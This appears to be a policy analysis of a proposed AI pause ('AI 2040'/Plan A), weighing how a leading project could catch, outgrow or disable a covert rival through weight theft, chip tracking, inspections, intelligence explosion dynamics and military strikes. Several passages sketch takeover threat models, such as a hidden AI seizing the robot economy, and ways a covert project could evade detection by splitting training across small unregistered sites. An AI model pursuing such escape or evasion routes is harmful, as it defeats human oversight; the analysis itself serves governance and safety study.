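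| What the project obtains | Remaining lead in training | Time to match the leader's current model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 300-fold | 2.5 years |
| The model's answers | 75-fold | 1.9 years |
| The methods | 30-fold | 1.5 years |
| The methods and the answers | 7.5-fold | 11 months |
| The weights | None for this model | No training needed |

Publishing the leader's methods removes its whole advantage in methods, however large, but leaves its advantage in hardware intact. If the covert project steals the model's weights, it doesn't need to train that model at all. It still has only a thirtieth of the leader's chips, so it can run far fewer copies. That could still be many copies, since 500,000 H100e would give the project almost a third of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

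Stolen weights also go out of date. If the leader keeps improving its models, the thief has to steal again or do its own research to keep up.

### How a pause uses up the lead

A paused leader's models don't improve, so even a very slow follower eventually catches up with them. How long this takes depends on how fast the follower's methods improve. Suppose the covert project has a thirtieth of the compute that went into the leader's frozen models and already knows the leader's methods. If it improves those methods tenfold a year, it catches up in about 18 months. At threefold a year, it needs about three years.

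The AI Futures Project seems to expect much slower progress from an isolated project. In the discussion, one of its members imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips improving its methods by "an OOM or two" (10- to 100-fold) between 2030 and 2040, which is 26 to 58 percent a year. At this rate, closing a 30-fold gap takes 7 to 15 years. A project with 500,000 H100e would presumably be somewhat faster, but the low rate largely explains why the scenario's covert project needs more than a decade.

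The main uncertainty is therefore how much outside research reaches the project. The tenfold and threefold rates come from a world in which many companies run experiments on millions of chips and publish some of the results. A covert project probably can't match those rates if it has to discover everything itself, but it might if it can read the rest of the world's research and the agreement hasn't made that research much slower.

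One critic thinks governments couldn't slow progress in AI methods by more than a factor of two. The critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague description of a new training dataset that turns out to make its models smarter. The American regulator is also dealing with complaints about biased models and about an ocean data center that harms fish. By the time it talks to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have probably copied the technique. If methods would otherwise improve tenfold a year, halving the pace would still leave about a threefold improvement each year. A covert project that could use all of that improvement would catch up with a paused leader in about three years.

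Theft and distillation mostly bring a follower up to the leader's level, since the follower can't get much from a frozen model beyond the capabilities it already has. To get ahead, the covert project needs new methods. But under a capability limit, the sanctioned projects have to stop at the limit even when someone discovers a method that would take them past it. If they publish the method, only the covert project is willing to use it fully.

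Leakage can also work in the leader's favor during a pause. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, and that slowing the United States would therefore slow China too. If most of a follower's improvement comes from copying, it will slow down when there is nothing new to copy. A pause in both research and capabilities would therefore hold back a covert project more than a pause in capabilities alone, though the project could still use whatever its own researchers discover.

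*AI 2040* doesn't try to preserve the American calendar lead. One of its aims is to let other companies and countries catch up, because the authors think it dangerous for a few people to control the most capable AI. When a reader asked whether the United States would have used up its whole lead by the end of the pause, the authors said it would not, because by 2040 improved verification would make them very confident that no covert project existed. Until then, the sanctioned projects' advantage over a covert one would be mostly in compute, and they would keep adding more.

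A complete shutdown would remove that advantage too. One proposal in the discussion was to destroy many of the world's AI chips and the machines that make them. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under *AI 2040*, because the sanctioned projects would have far more chips. The same project might gain a large advantage, the member said, if everyone else had given up advanced computing. By 2040 the covert project might be only a few years from automating AI research.

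The participant who proposed the shutdown argued that such a world would be safer. Without large data centers and robot factories to take over, a hidden AI would have to build its own, and other countries would probably notice and bomb them. In *AI 2040*, by contrast, it could try to seize some of the enormous computing and robot industry that the agreement had allowed to grow. This argument is good for projects that need an industrial base to do harm, but a shutdown offers much less protection against a project that can design a pathogen that a small laboratory could make.

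## How a lead helps find a covert project

A state can search for a hidden data center using satellites, records of electricity use and chip sales, inspectors and informants, none of which require better AI than its rivals have. A lead in AI shortens the time to detection only if it improves these methods or replaces them.

### Searching without a lead

A covert project is easiest to find when it keeps all its chips in one place. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) considers the largest data centers impossible to hide, because satellites can photograph the buildings and grid operators can measure the power they use. Researchers at Epoch AI already map American data centers from satellite images, building permits and other local documents, according to *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

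OpenAI's data centers had about 1.12 kilowatts of capacity for each H100e at the end of 2025. At that rate, a covert project with 500,000 H100e would draw about 560 megawatts. Future chips will need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, which would reduce the covert project's draw to about 140 megawatts. That is still as much as 100,000 American homes use.

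According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a state can learn the broad shape of another state's computing and power infrastructure on its own, but it needs the other state's cooperation to learn reliably what the computers are doing. It might find a large building with a large power supply, for example, without knowing what happens inside.

A project could also spread its chips over many small sites and train one model across all of them. Rahman modeled this with sites of at most 16 H100e, the size above which Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require registration. Each site would draw about 18 kilowatts, as much as 15 homes. About 4,700 sites, with $3.8 billion of hardware, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations within two years. This is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, but the method is inefficient, so the model would be only about as good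 as one trained with 2 × 10^25 operations in a single data center. The largest published run with this method used about 1/200 as many operations as Rahman's example, so nobody knows whether the method would work as well at that scale.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of hunting for secret data centers, because scattered sites are so hard to spot. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and a missing shipment is a clue even if nobody knows where it went. Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in declared data centers and installing cameras there. Future chips could also prove roughly where they are by answering signals from servers at known locations. If the answer arrives within two milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometers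 away, because no signal travels faster than light.

Today's chips mostly can't do this securely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of replacing four million H100s at $120 billion. Sales records also have gaps, as chip smuggling into China has shown. A project that rents its chips might be easier to catch. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) argues that cloud providers could probably recognize customers who split up their work to avoid regulation.

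Any of the people who install and maintain the equipment at each site could also reveal the project. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concludes that informants, chip tracking and inspections together make it highly unlikely that a scattered project could stay secret. But Rahman rates none of the individual methods higher than "medium" against a state.

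| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Rahman's rating against states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centers | Small, scattered sites | Not rated |
| Chip registry with location checks | Missing or relocated chips | Older and smuggled chips | Medium |
| Inspections at short notice | What is inside a suspected building | Sites that nobody suspects | Medium |
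| Whistleblower programs | The project's purpose and organization | Projects with few or loyal staff | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Unusual flows of data | Encrypted, ordinary-looking traffic | Very low |

Baker and colleagues divide verification into separate tasks, such as checking that declared data centers do only what their owners report and checking that no undeclared ones exist. An inspection system is about as good as its weakest part, because a cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. A leader whose AI is very good at auditing declared data centers may still take as long to find a hidden one as it would without that AI.

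The data center a covert project needs may also shrink while the leader is looking for it. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they expect violations to become easier as chips and methods improve. If methods improve tenfold each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years.

### How long secret programs stayed hidden

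Several states have hidden large weapons programs from rivals with much better technology.

| Program | Start | Exposure | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector and inspectors |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | A defector |
| Iran's centrifuge program | 1985 | 2002 | 17 years | An opposition group |
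| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | 2002 | 1 to 2 years | An opposition group |
| Fordow, Iran | About 2006 | 2009 | About 3 years | Foreign intelligence |

Iraq began enriching uranium in secret after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. One of its methods used enormous electromagnets, as the United States had done during the Second World War before switching to more efficient techniques. American analysts didn't expect anyone to revive the method. Analysts had not recognized the purpose of the main plant, at Tarmiya, when coalition aircraft bombed it during the 1991 Gulf War. IAEA inspectors had visited Iraq for years but had seen only what it declared.

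In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. A defector told American officials about the magnets, and in late June inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away. American satellites helped the inspectors follow the equipment, but only after analysts knew what to look for.

Biopreparat developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union while posing as a civilian pharmaceutical organization. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and experts argued about the cause for over a decade. Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's institutes, but from above a weapons plant can look like a vaccine plant. The West learned what the organization really did when one of its senior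 scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

About 30,000 people worked for Biopreparat at its height. If the average over its 16 secret years was half that, the staff worked 240,000 person-years before one of them exposed it. At that rate, a covert AI project with 2,000 staff would stay hidden for 120 years on average. A single case can't support a serious estimate, and leaving the Soviet Union was unusually difficult. But this one suggests that Rahman is right to expect little from whistleblower programs against a state.

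*Was Iran really racing for nukes?* (2025) recounts how an opposition group revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz at a press conference in 2002. American intelligence agencies were reportedly already watching the site. The searchers' technology probably mattered most at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain near Qom. Western agencies combined satellite images with other intelligence and suspected the site for years before the American, British and French leaders announced it in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about it a few days earlier. Neither plant was enriching uranium on a large scale yet, so both discoveries left time to respond.

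Other parts of Iran's program stayed hidden longer. Israeli agents stole an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues used it to identify a site where Iran had probably planned, in 2003 and 2004, to make uranium parts for several weapons a year. The IAEA and Western agencies had long been unable to work out how Iran meant to produce these parts.

The Jerusalem Post, citing leaked documents seen by *The Times*, reports that Israel had agents at several locations in Iran from 2010. Yet in November 2025 the IAEA still did not know the precise location of one Iranian enrichment plant, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity in Iran* suggests that a new enrichment facility is probably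 in a tunnel just north of Isfahan. Analysts have to infer this because satellite images can show that a tunnel exists but not what is in it.

The record leaves out any program that nobody has discovered, so typical secret programs may stay hidden even longer than these did. A covert AI project would be harder to hide in one respect, because it depends on chips that only a few companies make. But it might need much less time to become dangerous. Detection after three years, as at Fordow, would be soon enough to stop a project that needs 13 years, but too late to stop one that steals the leader's methods and catches up in 18 months.

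### What superior AI could add

Suppose that n clues about a project reach the searchers each year, and that they recognize each one for what it is with probability q. The average time until they recognize one is

1 / (n × q) years

Superior AI mainly raises q, the chance of recognizing a clue. With two clues a year and a 1 in 10 chance of recognizing each, detection takes five years on average. If AI raises the chance to 1 in 2, detection takes one year. Perfect recognition would reduce this to six months, and a larger lead could not shorten it further. If only one clue arrives per decade, even perfect recognition leaves an average wait of ten years.

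AI could help most in cases like Tarmiya, where the evidence existed. A system that compared every large industrial site with every known way of enriching uranium might have noticed that Tarmiya matched one. For a hidden data center, AI could compare chip shipments with electricity use, customs records and the careers of researchers who have stopped publishing. AI would have helped much less with Biopreparat, where the searchers had few clues and the Soviet government had an innocent explanation for the best one.

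AI might also infer secrets that no document reveals. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said in a closed meeting, from technological secrets, which concern the physical world. They think AI might, in an extreme case, roughly reconstruct such a meeting from what it knows about the people involved. A sufficiently capable AI could also discover a technological secret independently, as academics did when they published public-key cryptography years after Britain's signals intelligence agency had secretly invented it.

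A lead in AI research is more useful for working out a covert project's methods than for finding its location or staff. The leader may already have discovered most of the methods the project is using. The project's location and staff are social secrets, which the leader can infer only if the people involved leave some trace.

AI could be especially valuable for choosing where to send inspectors. Under their last nuclear arms treaty, the United States and Russia could each carry out 18 inspections a year. Suppose a project uses 3,000 small sites hidden among three million similar buildings. Eighteen random inspections would have a 2 percent chance of finding at least one. If AI could narrow the list to 30,000 buildings without excluding any of the hidden sites, the chance would rise to 85 percent. Rahman notes that even one discovered site can yield evidence that exposes the rest. However,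 without the right to inspect, the leader would have only a list of 30,000 suspicious buildings.

Better AI can't give inspectors a right of access or put a sensor inside a closed building. It may provide some access through hacking, since a leader that breaks into a supplier's network can read records nobody would have handed over. But hacking doesn't help with information the project keeps on paper or on computers with no outside connection.

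Scher and Thiergart describe how AI might make states more willing to allow access. If both sides trusted the same AI system, it could examine secret models or code and report only whether they complied with the agreement. States might accept this where they would refuse a human inspector. But a suspected state has little reason to trust its rival's best model, especially if it can't understand how the model works. A less advanced system that both sides had built and tested together would probably be more useful.

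The hidden project's host can use AI too. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but also produce vast amounts of disinformation and noise, and that counterintelligence services will use it to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their sources. It concludes that human sources will become more important. A host probably wouldn't need the world's best AI to invent false leads or watch known officers, so being a few months behind might not hurt it much.

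### Discoveries with little to observe

Most ways of finding a secret program depend on the program being large. Weapons scientists have needed laboratories, suppliers, test sites and thousands of colleagues. Pruet and colleagues point out that science has been somewhat transparent because it depends on people, and that AI could remove that transparency. They think an important advance made in a small data center might be "essentially impossible for an adversary to see from outside".

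Defectors ended the secrecy of Biopreparat, but they would be less likely to expose a covert project that uses AI to do its research. Fewer people would know about the project, and each of them would be easier to watch. A project with 20 trusted staff would have a hundredth as many potential defectors as one with 2,000. A covert project might therefore become hardest to find just after it automates AI research, when the leader has the least time left to find it.

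How serious this is depends on what the project is trying to discover. A better training method or a new way to break encryption can be developed entirely on a computer. A new material or submarine detector has to be physically built and tested, which would create new clues. Pruet and colleagues expect some traditional warning signs to disappear and think entirely new ones may emerge, but they don't say what the new ones would be.

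A small data center also limits how much research the project can do. If research depends as heavily on compute as the AI Futures Project believes, a project small enough to escape notice would usually progress slowly. But if a few thousand chips are enough for an important discovery, the leader may first learn of the project when someone uses the result.

### Which lead shortens the search

Of the three measures, a calendar lead is probably the least connected to detection time. How well the searcher can read satellite images or customs records depends on how good its own AI is, which doesn't improve when the covert project falls another six months behind. The gap matters more where the two sides' AI systems compete directly, as in hacking or in creating and recognizing false evidence.

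A larger lead in effective compute can mean a longer search if the lead is larger because the covert project is smaller. Suppose the project has 50,000 H100e instead of 500,000, so the leader has 300 times its hardware instead of 30 times. The smaller project would be harder to find because it would use 56 megawatts instead of 560 and leave a tenth as many chips missing from the records. If methods improve tenfold a year, it would also need one more year to match the leader's current models, so the leader is better off only if the search takes less than a year longer. Adding to the leader's own compute doesn't make the project harder to find, but beyond some point the extra AI analysts would have no new evidence to examine.

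Capability thresholds are the most informative measure of a lead, provided they concern skills that produce or interpret evidence rather than general ability in mathematics or writing. An AI that can break into well-defended networks could suddenly give the leader years of a covert project's correspondence. An AI that can connect scattered records could make a few inspections far more effective.

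Even these thresholds would predict detection time only loosely, because so much depends on access. In Iraq, American technical superiority failed to reveal the magnets for nine years, but inspectors found them within three months of getting the right to search anywhere. The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project has less than a 10 percent chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. That estimate also depends on access, since it assumes an agreement under which both sides can trace chips and inspect data centers.

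## Whether the leader pulls away or is caught

If nobody finds the covert project, the leader can still neutralize it by outgrowing it. Two feedback loops could help. Better AI can do more of the research that improves AI, and AI can earn income that pays for more chips, factories and AI. But either loop may stall, and the covert project can run the research loop too.

### When research speeds itself up

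*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intelligence explosion might not follow once machines can design better machines, because improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. I. J. Good had thought the explosion was certain. Whether progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI research work a given stock of chips can do.

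Suppose AI does all the research and the developer gets no more chips. If r is above one, each doubling of research more than doubles the supply of automated researchers, which is more than the next doubling requires, so progress accelerates. If r is exactly one, progress continues at a constant rate, and if it is below one, progress slows. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

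It also matters how far above one r is. If the automated researchers never duplicate each other's work, the pace of progress is proportional to

E^(1 − 1/r)

where E is software efficiency. The table applies this formula to estimates that Tadepalli (2026) gives in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. It assumes that efficiency is improving tenfold a year at the start, which is Epoch AI's best guess for algorithmic progress.

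| r | Where the estimate comes from | Pace after efficiency doubles | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 13% slower | Never |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's own estimate | 5% faster | 6 years |
| 1.26 | Computer vision | 15% faster | 1.9 years |
| 1.89 | Language models | 39% faster | 10 months |

Tadepalli assumes a slower starting rate, about 2.5-fold a year, which would make all these periods two and a half times as long. An explosion with r at 1.07 would then take 15 years to speed progress up tenfold, which is too slow to be much use to a leader trying to outgrow a rival.

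Tadepalli also argues that a high r isn't enough. The usual models treat many weak researchers as equivalent to one strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and adds the condition that the share of research tasks AI can do at all must also grow fast enough, or the remaining human work will limit the pace of research.

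Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to check the second condition. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. This gives returns of 3.45, well above one. The efficiency condition is less certain to hold, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold 49 percent of the time. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support one. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth.

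The loop doesn't seem to be self-sustaining yet. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it would become self-sustaining if a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain per point has been about 9 percent, though it has been increasing. This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled, because Anthropic has also been adding chips, and a self-sustaining acceleration would continue without more of them.

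### What an explosion does to a lead

If two projects have equal resources and share no discoveries, an intelligence explosion doesn't change how many months apart they are. But once the leader is progressing ten times as fast as today, a six-month lead represents progress that would now take five years.

A leader with more compute also widens its lead in time. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the leader's explosion takes one year, a follower that starts six months later with a tenth of the compute would need five years and finish four and a half years behind.

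Under this estimate, speed is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.7, close to the 0.75 that would explain the 13 years in *AI 2040*. At 0.7, a covert project with a thirtieth of a leading lab's compute would need about 11 years to do what the lab does in one.

Even so, the covert project could still do a lot of research. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does research at an expert level, one frontier developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. With a thirtieth of that compute, the covert project could run the equivalent of tens of thousands, while frontier companies now employ thousands. It could also skip much of the work by stealing the leader's methods or models.

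The lead may not last either. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* takes an intermediate view, in which software alone produces more than three years' worth of progress at recent rates. If the leader's progress then slows, the follower can go through the same burst later and close most of the gap, so the leader would have to use its advantage before that happens.

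### Whether experiments hold research back

Automated researchers still need chips to test their ideas. If they have a million new ideas but can run only a thousand experiments, most of the extra thinking may be wasted. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily thinking can replace experiments, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above one, researchers can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments better, but if it is below one, the shortage of compute eventually limits progress however many researchers there are.

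One study examined four AI companies between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by using far more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, so an explosion is possible.

But frontier models also grew, so if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, each experiment became more expensive even though computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments this way, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

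The second result is especially shaky. Lacking better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this nearly fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. The one-third figure is also doubtful because Epoch AI found that most of the compute at AI companies goes to experiments. The 27 observations aren't enough to determine which model is right.

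Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at doing so. Epoch AI is also undecided about whether a software intelligence explosion is likely. It thinks earlier studies underestimated the pace of software progress, which makes an explosion more likely. But it also thinks they ignored methods that work only at a large scale, which makes one less likely. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that the existing data are too weak and that researchers should run experiments designed to answer the question.

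A bottleneck could prevent endless acceleration but still let progress speed up greatly. According to *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one version of the economists' formula, with σ a little below one, implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Six months at that speed would produce as much progress as 15 years at today's pace. This limit may be too low. A critic of the formula points out that people in a world with much slower chips could have used it to conclude that today's hardware would speed up AI progress only about fourfold.

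Scarce compute slows the leader's explosion, but it slows a covert project even more, because a project with few chips can run few experiments. Tadepalli's 49 percent does not account for this bottleneck, so the share would be lower if experiments turned out to be a serious constraint.

### Growing at 150 percent against 100 percent

The economic loop is slower but easier to calculate. In the example of unequal growth from *Introducing Plan A*, the American economy becomes 2.5 times as large each year and the Chinese economy twice as large. If they start out equal, the ratio between them after n years is

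(2.5 / 2)^n

After ten years this is 9.3. At growth rates of 3 and 2 percent, the ratio after ten years would be only 1.1.

The Chinese economy in the example has grown about 1,000-fold, and at its own rate it would reach America's current size in another 3.2 years. A ninefold gap in size is therefore only about a three-year lead. The gap also takes time to open. After 18 months, long enough for a covert project that already has the leader's methods to match a paused leader, the American economy would be only 1.4 times as large as China's.

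This kind of growth would help the leader much more against a covert project than against a whole country. A hidden project can't build thousands of factories or sell its AI to millions of customers without revealing itself. If the project stays the same size while the sanctioned economy doubles every year, the ratio between them grows about 1,000-fold in a decade.

But a leader that outgrows a hidden project also outgrows the countries keeping the agreement. *Introducing Plan A* presents the ninefold gap as a danger because it could start another arms race. It proposes confining AI-assisted growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor.

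### When a head start becomes permanent

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND Corporation report, models when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes lasting economic dominance. In the model, AI can completely replace human workers, and two blocs differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. The leader gets a temporary head start of 3 to 24 months, and the model tracks the outcome over 20 years.

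Two things tend to close the gap: the follower learns the leader's technology, and it catches up in putting AI to use. Other forces widen the gap. Using AI more widely generates data that improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. When hardware is plentiful and research doesn't speed itself up, the gap keeps growing if

β × ρ > λx × λz

Here β is how strongly use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. λx and λz are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close on their own.

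In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps close at 0.2 a year, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The left side is 0.81 and the right side is 0.04, so the leader pulls away. In another, both gaps close at 0.25 a year, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The left side is then 0.005 and the right side is 0.0625, so the lead disappears.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can pull away by spending its extra income on chips. For example, if the leader earns 100 times as much as the follower and invests a tenth of that in hardware, it spends ten times the follower's entire yearly income.

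Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions and counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The results depend partly on how quickly investment follows productivity.

| Head start | Gap eventually closes | 100-fold gap, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45% | 53% |
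| 12 months | 20–21% | 46% | 57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58% | 62% |

The length of the head start makes almost no difference to whether the gap closes, because that depends on the feedback. A leader three months ahead and one two years ahead face much the same odds. A longer head start mainly makes an extreme gap more likely within the 20 years.

The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they should not be read as forecasts. In about five-eighths of the simulations, a lead in technology reinforces itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion. These simulations produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. The gap reached 100-fold in only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so simulations, or about 5 percent. In this model, extreme economic dominance usually depends on the disputed research loop.

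The research loop also makes the leader harder to stop. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower starts obstructing the leader once the income gap reaches fivefold, for example by restricting its access to chips. The strongest obstruction prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 12 percent of cases with one.

Even with an explosion, the leader usually takes a long time to become dominant in this model. In a summary also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an explosion and 14.5 without, though the fastest cases take three. Sytsma also cautions that the model measures income, not military power. A covert project with a hundredth of the leader's income could still release a pathogen. Growth may not help much there because, as Chan and colleagues explain, a virus spreads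 by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

### A year's progress in two weeks

Davidson's main criticism of Plan A, the proposal in *AI 2040*, is that the compute that lets sanctioned projects outgrow a small hidden one could also make cheating by a large member of the agreement far more dangerous. From about 2030, the plan holds back progress in methods while the world keeps building data centers, which Davidson compares to dry tinder piled up beside a contained fire.

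By the AI Futures Project's figures, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, it would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and 625 times as fast in 2040. An explosion that would take a year with the starting level of compute would take about two weeks in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

A country could attempt this secretly inside its declared data centers, and it could use published methods that regulators had banned. More countries and companies would acquire enough compute to try as the decade went on. Each might fear that another would cheat first, which would give it a reason to cheat sooner.

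One objection is that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If researchers have to wait a week to see whether a change worked, more chips won't shorten the wait. Chan and colleagues think training runs are probably the most important slow step, since they can take three months or more. Developers might avoid some of that delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much time that would save.

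Suppose a share f of the original year can't be sped up and everything else becomes s times as fast. The explosion then takes

f + (1 − f) / s years

| Date | Compute compared with 2030 | Everything speeds up | A tenth of the year can't be sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 37 days |

If even a tenth of the work is fixed, the 14 hours become more than five weeks, and most of the compute added after 2033 does nothing to speed up the explosion. The fivefold estimate is also uncertain. If speed rose only with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example using Gan's model, a year would shrink to about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

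The objection is a good reason to doubt that anyone could go through an explosion in a day. It does much less to ease concern about the timing condition, because five weeks is still a very short time for other governments to detect the violation, agree on what it means and stop it. Plan A relies on a mutual threat to destroy a cheater's data centers, and that threat would have to work within those five weeks.

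The criticism matters more if scarce compute would otherwise prevent an explosion, because the plan removes that bottleneck. Davidson thinks this could make matters much worse if the danger without the plan was modest. If an explosion was already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster changes little.

### Advancing or shutting down

Davidson leans toward the opposite policy, freezing the number of chips and letting capabilities grow slowly through better methods. An explosion would then stay closer to its original speed. Changing course would also be easier, since governments can add data centers later but would be reluctant to destroy existing ones. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges the concern about dry tinder and suggests that a version of the plan that limits compute might also be easier to enforce.

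The drawback of relying on better methods is that a covert project can copy them, while it can't copy data centers. Davidson would therefore favor methods that are hard to copy, as Plan A does. Improving methods alone might also make AI less safe by pushing developers toward "neuralese", internal reasoning that people can't read. With plenty of compute, they can instead use large models that reason in readable text.

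Hardware growth is much better protection against a small covert project. In 2029, a project with 100,000 H100e would have 1/2,000 of the world's expected compute. If the rest of the world's stock then grew 10,000-fold, the project's share would fall to 1/20,000,000. These numbers support the earlier argument that such a project matters little under Plan A but could be dangerous under a complete shutdown, when its chips might be the most powerful AI cluster in the world.

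That argument assumes that a huge number of AIs can contain a smaller number of better ones. Plan A stops improving the sanctioned AIs in the mid-2030s, when they are about as capable as the best humans, and after that their advantage grows mostly in numbers. If Tadepalli is right that no number of students can replace an outstanding researcher, billions of expert-level AIs might fail to contain a few that are far more capable. The plan then depends on the covert project staying below that level, which the AI Futures Project expects it to do for more than a decade.

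Supporters of a shutdown expect other countries to notice and bomb any industry that a hidden AI tried to build. Suppose the AI starts with a secret workshop that produces $100 million of goods a year, and its output grows 150 percent a year, as in the earlier example. Output would take about ten years to reach $1 trillion a year. Long before then, the AI would need power plants, mines and thousands of shipments that satellites and customs officials could detect.

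Under Plan A, an AI that seized even a small part of the existing robot economy could skip those ten years. One supporter of a shutdown estimates a more than 70 percent chance that spies would uncover the covert project itself, but concedes that a shutdown would fail against a superintelligence able to build an unbeatable army of microscopic robots in a basement.

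## What it takes to disable a rival's project

A leader that can't outgrow a covert project, or doesn't have time to, may try to disable it. The difficulty depends mostly on who protects the project. Bombing a hidden data center is harder in a nuclear-armed state than in a weak one, and removing the nuclear-armed state's ability to retaliate is far harder still.

| Target | What the leader must do | Main obstacle | Need for an AI lead |
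|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site in a weak state | Find it and hit it | Finding it, or reaching it underground | Possibly none |
| Hidden site in a nuclear-armed state | Damage it without starting a nuclear war | Escalation | Useful for hacking, but no protection against retaliation |
| A state's nuclear forces | Destroy or block almost every weapon at once | Near-certainty of success | Probably a very large lead, held for years |

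In the easiest case, disabling a rival's secret project can take little technology. Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor with good spies, ordinary bombs and a way past Syria's air defenses, but no AI. Syria had spent several years building the reactor in its eastern desert, inside a building designed to hide its purpose. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs taken inside in early 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed the building about six months later. Israel didn't announce the raid, which made it easier for Syria to do nothing in response.

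A buried site is harder to disable. In June 2025, the United States dropped 12 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow, the Iranian plant inside a mountain. Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week but had no bomb that could reach so deep. Better AI wouldn't have given Israel such a bomb in time. AI would help more with sabotage by hacking, such as the Stuxnet attack that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

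Destroying a site may not end the project. Iraq turned to secret enrichment after it lost the Osirak reactor, and an AI project can keep copies of its model on a few storage devices elsewhere. But the AI project would lose its chips, which might be very hard to replace under an agreement that tracks new ones.

If the host has nuclear weapons, the leader also has to worry about what happens after a successful attack. In 1969, during border fighting with China, Soviet officials sounded out other governments about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier, and the Soviet Union had an enormous advantage in weapons, but it didn't attack.

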